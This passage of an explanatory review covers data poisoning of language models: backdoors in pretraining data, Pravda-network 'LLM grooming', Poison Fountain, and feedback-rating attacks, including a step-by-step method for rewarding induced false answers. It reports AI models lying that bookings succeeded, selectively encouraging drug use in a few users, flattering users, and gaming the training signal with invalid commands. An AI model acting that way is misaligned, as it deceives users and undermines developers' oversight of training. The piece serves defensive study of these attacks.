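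A third attack used no trigger. It biased models towards one company's products over a competitor's, or towards false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The bias persisted after post-training, including on questions that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

The remaining attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, but their answers to prompts with the trigger were often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn the behavior, because they had received only about 5 percent of the usual pretraining. The failure is therefore poor evidence that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a stronger model.

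The study of web comments gives a more encouraging result for the attack without a trigger. The study trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters to favor Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. It measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favored the attacker's preferred company. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens were poison. Instruction tuning means training the pretrained model on examples of helpful answers.

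| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less of the effect even though they trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poison share, the largest model's data contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest's. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so chance could explain the small differences in the last two rows, but it is a less likely explanation for the fall from 40 percent.

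Zhang and colleagues did not find this pattern. In their tests, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that leaked prompts, and the other attacks showed no clear relationship with size. The studies used different poison, post-training data and models, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Larger models may learn more from instruction tuning, but neither study tested that. Both studies also only used models with up to 7 billion parameters.

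The lowest poison share in these tests was 0.001 percent, or about 520,000 tokens for the largest model. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the training set, and an attacker would have to post around 260,000 to get that many through the filters. In the experiment, this amount of poison shifted the largest model's preferences by 11.2 points after pretraining, but by only 2.3 after instruction tuning.

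Attackers therefore face a trade-off. Gibberish backdoors survive post-training well, but their random characters are easy to remove from the data before training. Plausible claims get through the filters and rewriting, but instruction tuning weakened them. An ordinary-looking trigger may avoid some of this trade-off, as the file path did in Hu and colleagues' agents. However, Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison and did not test whether that poison would survive a developer's filters.

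### Learned or looked up

Evidence from real chatbots is harder to interpret because many of them search the web before answering. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from some of the results to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on that text. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

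Retrieval is an easier target for a propagandist than training. A false page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and it competes only with the few other pages the search returns. But it loses its influence when the search engine drops it or the chatbot's developer blocks the site. A falsehood learned in training can affect answers even with web search turned off, and blocking the site afterward doesn't remove it from the model.

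The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its main English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

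NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots. The company, which tracks misinformation, asked each one about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither.

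These figures are weak evidence about training. In 56 of the answers, the chatbot linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, which suggests the claim came from retrieval. The audit doesn't establish where the other false answers came from. Some may have come from other websites, and some from the question, because a model may accept a false assumption or follow an instruction to write propaganda. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", although it also warns about training.

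Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do count a false claim as misinformation if the only qualification is "a caveat urging caution".

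Almost all citations of Pravda sites in the smaller study came in response to very specific questions that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute these citations to data voids, topics on which a search finds little trustworthy information. They argue that successful grooming would have produced them across all kinds of questions.

That argument is a sound reply to the claim that the network has corrupted chatbots' answers in general. It is a weaker reply to the claim of targeted poisoning, because that would also work best on obscure subjects. An attacker can also create a data void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have reported something that didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

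For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. The difference between the earlier 5 percent and this 70 percent isn't evidence of a trend, because GDI picked only the hardest subjects and also counted claims that a chatbot repeated with a warning.

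GDI also tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Other websites may have repeated the claims, or the model may have learned some of them in training, but this test can't distinguish between these explanations. Missing citations don't show that a claim came from training either, because one of Claude's two web search methods produced no citations.

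The network could still reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites the network as a reason for filtering Russian propaganda out of the training data. Blocking known addresses is only a partial solution because the network keeps adding new ones and mostly copies stories available elsewhere.

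### Campaigns against the models themselves

Other groups openly want to make AI less useful. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of damaged training data. The data includes code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). At the time, nobody knew how many websites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the material out.

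The project faces a harder task than someone planting a backdoor, because general damage depends on the poison's share of the data. The organizers would need either a great many websites or errors concentrated in subjects with few correct examples. But code that looks like it works and has a subtle bug resembles ordinary human code, so simple filters for nonsense would probably miss it.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post false stories for AI systems to pick up. Their best-known success was a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it to people who asked whether the president was dead. The error appeared to have been corrected by August 19.

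Retrieval is a much more likely explanation than the one AdNews reports, that the model had "absorbed" the story. A search summary draws on the pages the search has just found, so a false story can appear in it without any retraining. The incident shows that a small group can mislead people through a chatbot, at least briefly, but it is not evidence that the group changed a model's weights.

### Has poison harmed a deployed model through training?

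There is better evidence that state media have influenced deployed models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). In one, they found that models were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is only a correlation, and differences in what ordinary people write could also produce it. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Waight and colleagues conclude from the six studies together that government control of the media already affects models through their training data.

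State media can make up a large part of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in web data of the kind used for training. They account for 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web data, so other text dilutes them much less than it would in a huge English collection.

Whether this counts as poisoning depends on intent. Governments controlled newspapers long before language models existed, and most of these articles were presumably written for human readers. But models learn from them the same way whatever their purpose, and the findings give governments a reason to publish with future models in mind.

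No one has publicly documented a case of outsiders deliberately harming a deployed language model by planting text on the web for it to learn. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used their expired-domain attack on two image datasets and found none. The Pravda network may have tried to influence training, but the audits do not show that it succeeded. No one has measured an effect from Poison Fountain.

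This absence of cases is only weak reassurance, because AI companies rarely publish their training data and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using different amounts of poison, and check which ones still work in the finished model. This would show developers how much poison a backdoor needs to survive their full training process.

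## Does learning from user interactions repeat the problem?

Learning from user interactions is the form of language model training closest to a detector that retrains on live traffic. The developer collects ratings and conversations directly from users, whereas web text has to get past a crawler and several filters before it can influence a model. Users can also see how the product behaves after an update.

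### How a click becomes a training signal

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, the developer can train on that rating directly. One method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to an earlier copy of the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead needs two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the user preferred.

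In a code editor, users don't have to rate anything. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward used in training. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

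0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favors showing a suggestion when programmers would accept it more than 25 percent of the time. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of the method in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

Attackers can also press Tab to accept suggestions. Suppose honest programmers accept an insecure suggestion 20 percent of the time, so the model is learning to show it less often. If the attacker's accounts see a share s of these suggestions and always accept them, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2(1 − s) + s, which passes 25 percent once s exceeds 6.25 percent. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so an attacker would struggle to reach that share for everyday code. For a rarely used programming library, a handful of accounts might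 be enough. Clicks and ratings are labels, but they don't protect against poisoning the way independent labels do, because attackers can supply them.

### What companies collect, and how often they retrain

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on chats if the user allows it and may also train on rated conversations.

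Code assistants are also starting to learn from user interactions. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. The data includes the code they accept or modify, their ratings and the surrounding code. GitHub excludes data from business customers, and OpenAI does so by default, but an attacker can still contribute data through a consumer account.

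Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain noted in 2025 that most companies other than Cursor train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model only every few months. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next round of training. In 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version every five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

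Cursor retrains quickly because its training method works best on responses from the current version of the model. The same speed would let an attacker see the effect of one batch of feedback within hours and adjust the next. The displacement formulas for the averaging detector don't carry over to a neural network, so we can't use them to estimate how far such an attacker would get. The model also keeps its adjusted weights from one version to the next, with no fixed retraining window after which poison drops out, so a harmful change could last until later feedback reverses it.

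### What one user's ratings can do

Hillel and colleagues describe three reasons people have considered user feedback low-risk. Ratings from many other users dilute any one person's ratings, preference training changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can rate answers but can't write them.

The last reason is the easiest to get around. A user can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then reward it only when it picks the false one. The randomness matters because a reward can't reinforce a statement the model never produces, and can hardly increase the likelihood of one it always produces. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-5, it gave the false answer 43 percent of the time. The user can also add an ordinary question on the subject to the prompt, so that training connects the false statement with the question.

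The researchers tested the attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly using KTO. They mixed the poisoned feedback with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to accept that a fictional animal called a wag lives in African jungles.

| Test | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
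| Fictional animal, multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | 65% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | 80.7% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100 | 10,000 | 73% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 | 1,800 | 60% |
| False facts, open-ended | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16% |

Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5 percent of the time. The attack raised this to 65 percent, which is a large increase, but each question had only two options, so random guessing would give 50 percent. Without the added question, the attack raised the rate to 51 percent, about what guessing would produce. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

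Preference training can change a model's factual claims as well as its style. When the researchers put false question-and-answer pairs directly into the feedback data, which an ordinary user could not do, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93 percent of open-ended answers. The attack available to ordinary users was much weaker. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40 percent of them poisoned, the model still gave its usual open-ended answers about the animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of its answers repeated the false claims.

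Teaching the model to write insecure code was easier. After the attack, 60 percent of its open-ended solutions switched off the check that a program is talking to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact. If they are right, people who call feedback low-risk have overstated their case but noticed a real difference.

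The table's third row shows that ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. The 100 poisoned examples made up about 1 percent of the feedback, yet the model chose the false news 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. The ordinary feedback concerned other subjects, so little of it contradicted the attacker, just as pages about gardening don't weaken a backdoor. But this doesn't show that one person can outweigh others who rate the same claim. As with web text, popular subjects are probably better protected than obscure ones.

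The attack was also much less effective with DPO. The paper reports 11 percent for multiple-choice questions about the fictional animal, apparently relative to the model before training, and 5 percent for open-ended ones. It calls these effects comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with the 65 percent figure.

These experiments used simulated feedback logs, and the researchers could not test the private safeguards of commercial products. The researchers also trained the model directly on the ratings. A company that first trains a reward model, as the developers of Meta's chatbot did, might get a different result. The experiments make it plausible that a single user could change a deployed model's answers on a narrow subject. It is more plausible that the user could change a coding habit than teach the model a new fact.

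### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a popular example of users corrupting a system that learns from them, but neither of Microsoft's explanations establishes that users' messages changed the underlying model. The company released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016), and later blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

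Some of Tay's offensive tweets involved no learning, because Tay would repeat phrases that people sent it. Others may have come from data Microsoft collected before the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes that data as anonymized public text and material by professional comedians. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity pointed to an apparently witty reply that duplicated a month-old one, and argued that most of Tay's best-known replies were probably near copies of old text. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after its release, but was guessing from outside the company.

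When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay wasn't simply repeating the user's words, but its answer could have come from the original data or from something users sent that day. Better evidence of poisoning would be a question that Tay answered harmlessly at first and offensively later, even though the person asking hadn't supplied the words. Tay's case is good evidence that strangers will quickly try to make a public chatbot misbehave, but weak evidence that they can do so by retraining it.

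### A shift without an attacker

In a clearer case, feedback appears to have changed a deployed model even though nobody was attacking it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believed the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,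 says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial was poor protection because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The expert testers didn't depend on those ratings because they used their own judgment of how the model should behave.

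In the contamination model, ε was zero. The ratings were genuine, but they rewarded something other than what OpenAI wanted. A robust average would not have helped, because it limits the influence of a minority, and this preference was common among ordinary users.

### When only a few users reward harm

A minority can also shift a model without meaning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot with KTO on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

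In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. When only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98 percent did not prevent this, because the chatbot could please both groups by treating them differently. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without an attacker, with the user's personality as the trigger. In standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored the same as the original model.

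The simulated users made the task easier than it would be in practice. Their descriptions hinted that the vulnerable ones were gullible, although Williams and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on that particular hint. They acknowledge that some of the feedback was also unrealistic. They saw similar harmful behavior when they trained larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

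Cursor had a related problem when training Composer on interactions with real users. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. In both cases, discarding data gave the model a way to avoid bad ratings.

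Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training, because real people want their work done and react badly when it isn't. That is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker who is rewarding insecure code has no reason to complain about it.

### Defenses for feedback data

A cap on how many ratings each account can contribute makes it harder to send many false ones, though it doesn't identify them. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples were enough to have a large effect. If a developer accepted at most five ratings from each account, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which is not much of an obstacle if accounts are free. Requiring payment or a long history would help more, but it would mean ignoring newcomers. The cap also has to be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because an account that could supply up to 1 percent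 of all the feedback in that experiment could have sent all 100 examples.

Developers can apply such a cap only while they know which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy, but a company that does this has to apply its caps first or keep an anonymous code for each account. Caps would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because it didn't depend on a few people sending many ratings.

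Trusted raters add information about the answers themselves. Some code is easy to verify because ordinary software can detect a disabled security check. Facts take longer to verify, and nobody can review every interaction with a popular product. If reviewers checked a random 1 percent of the feedback in the financial news experiment, they would have about a 37 percent chance of missing all 100 poisoned examples. It would be better to focus on subjects where a few accounts supply most of the ratings. An AI reviewer can read far more, but the booking experiment shows the risk of training a model against a reviewer that misses certain problems.

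Waiting before training on feedback gives honest users time to change their minds. A programmer who accepts bad code may delete it the next day, and a customer eventually discovers that there is no booking. Cursor already measures whether edits stay in the code, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But an attacker can leave insecure code in a private project forever. A delay helps against attackers only if it brings in outside evidence, as with the averaging detector. Delay also makes the feedback less useful for a method like Cursor's, which depends on data from the current model.

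Tests before release can catch a bad update, whatever caused it, if they check for the specific problem it introduced. General tests missed the false facts in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the targeted encouragement of drug use, and the flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI responded to the flattery by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before releasing it, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to try it out.

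A developer can't write a test in advance for every fact an attacker might target, but it has the prompts that received feedback. It could remove any special instructions from those prompts, ask the old and new models the remaining questions, and look for answers that changed. This comparison would reveal if the new model had started describing wags as real animals, however many accounts the attacker had used. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting a model's responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, and note that outsiders can't do this because they don't have the data. Someone would still have to check whether each new answer was true, because a model's answers also change when it learns about real events.
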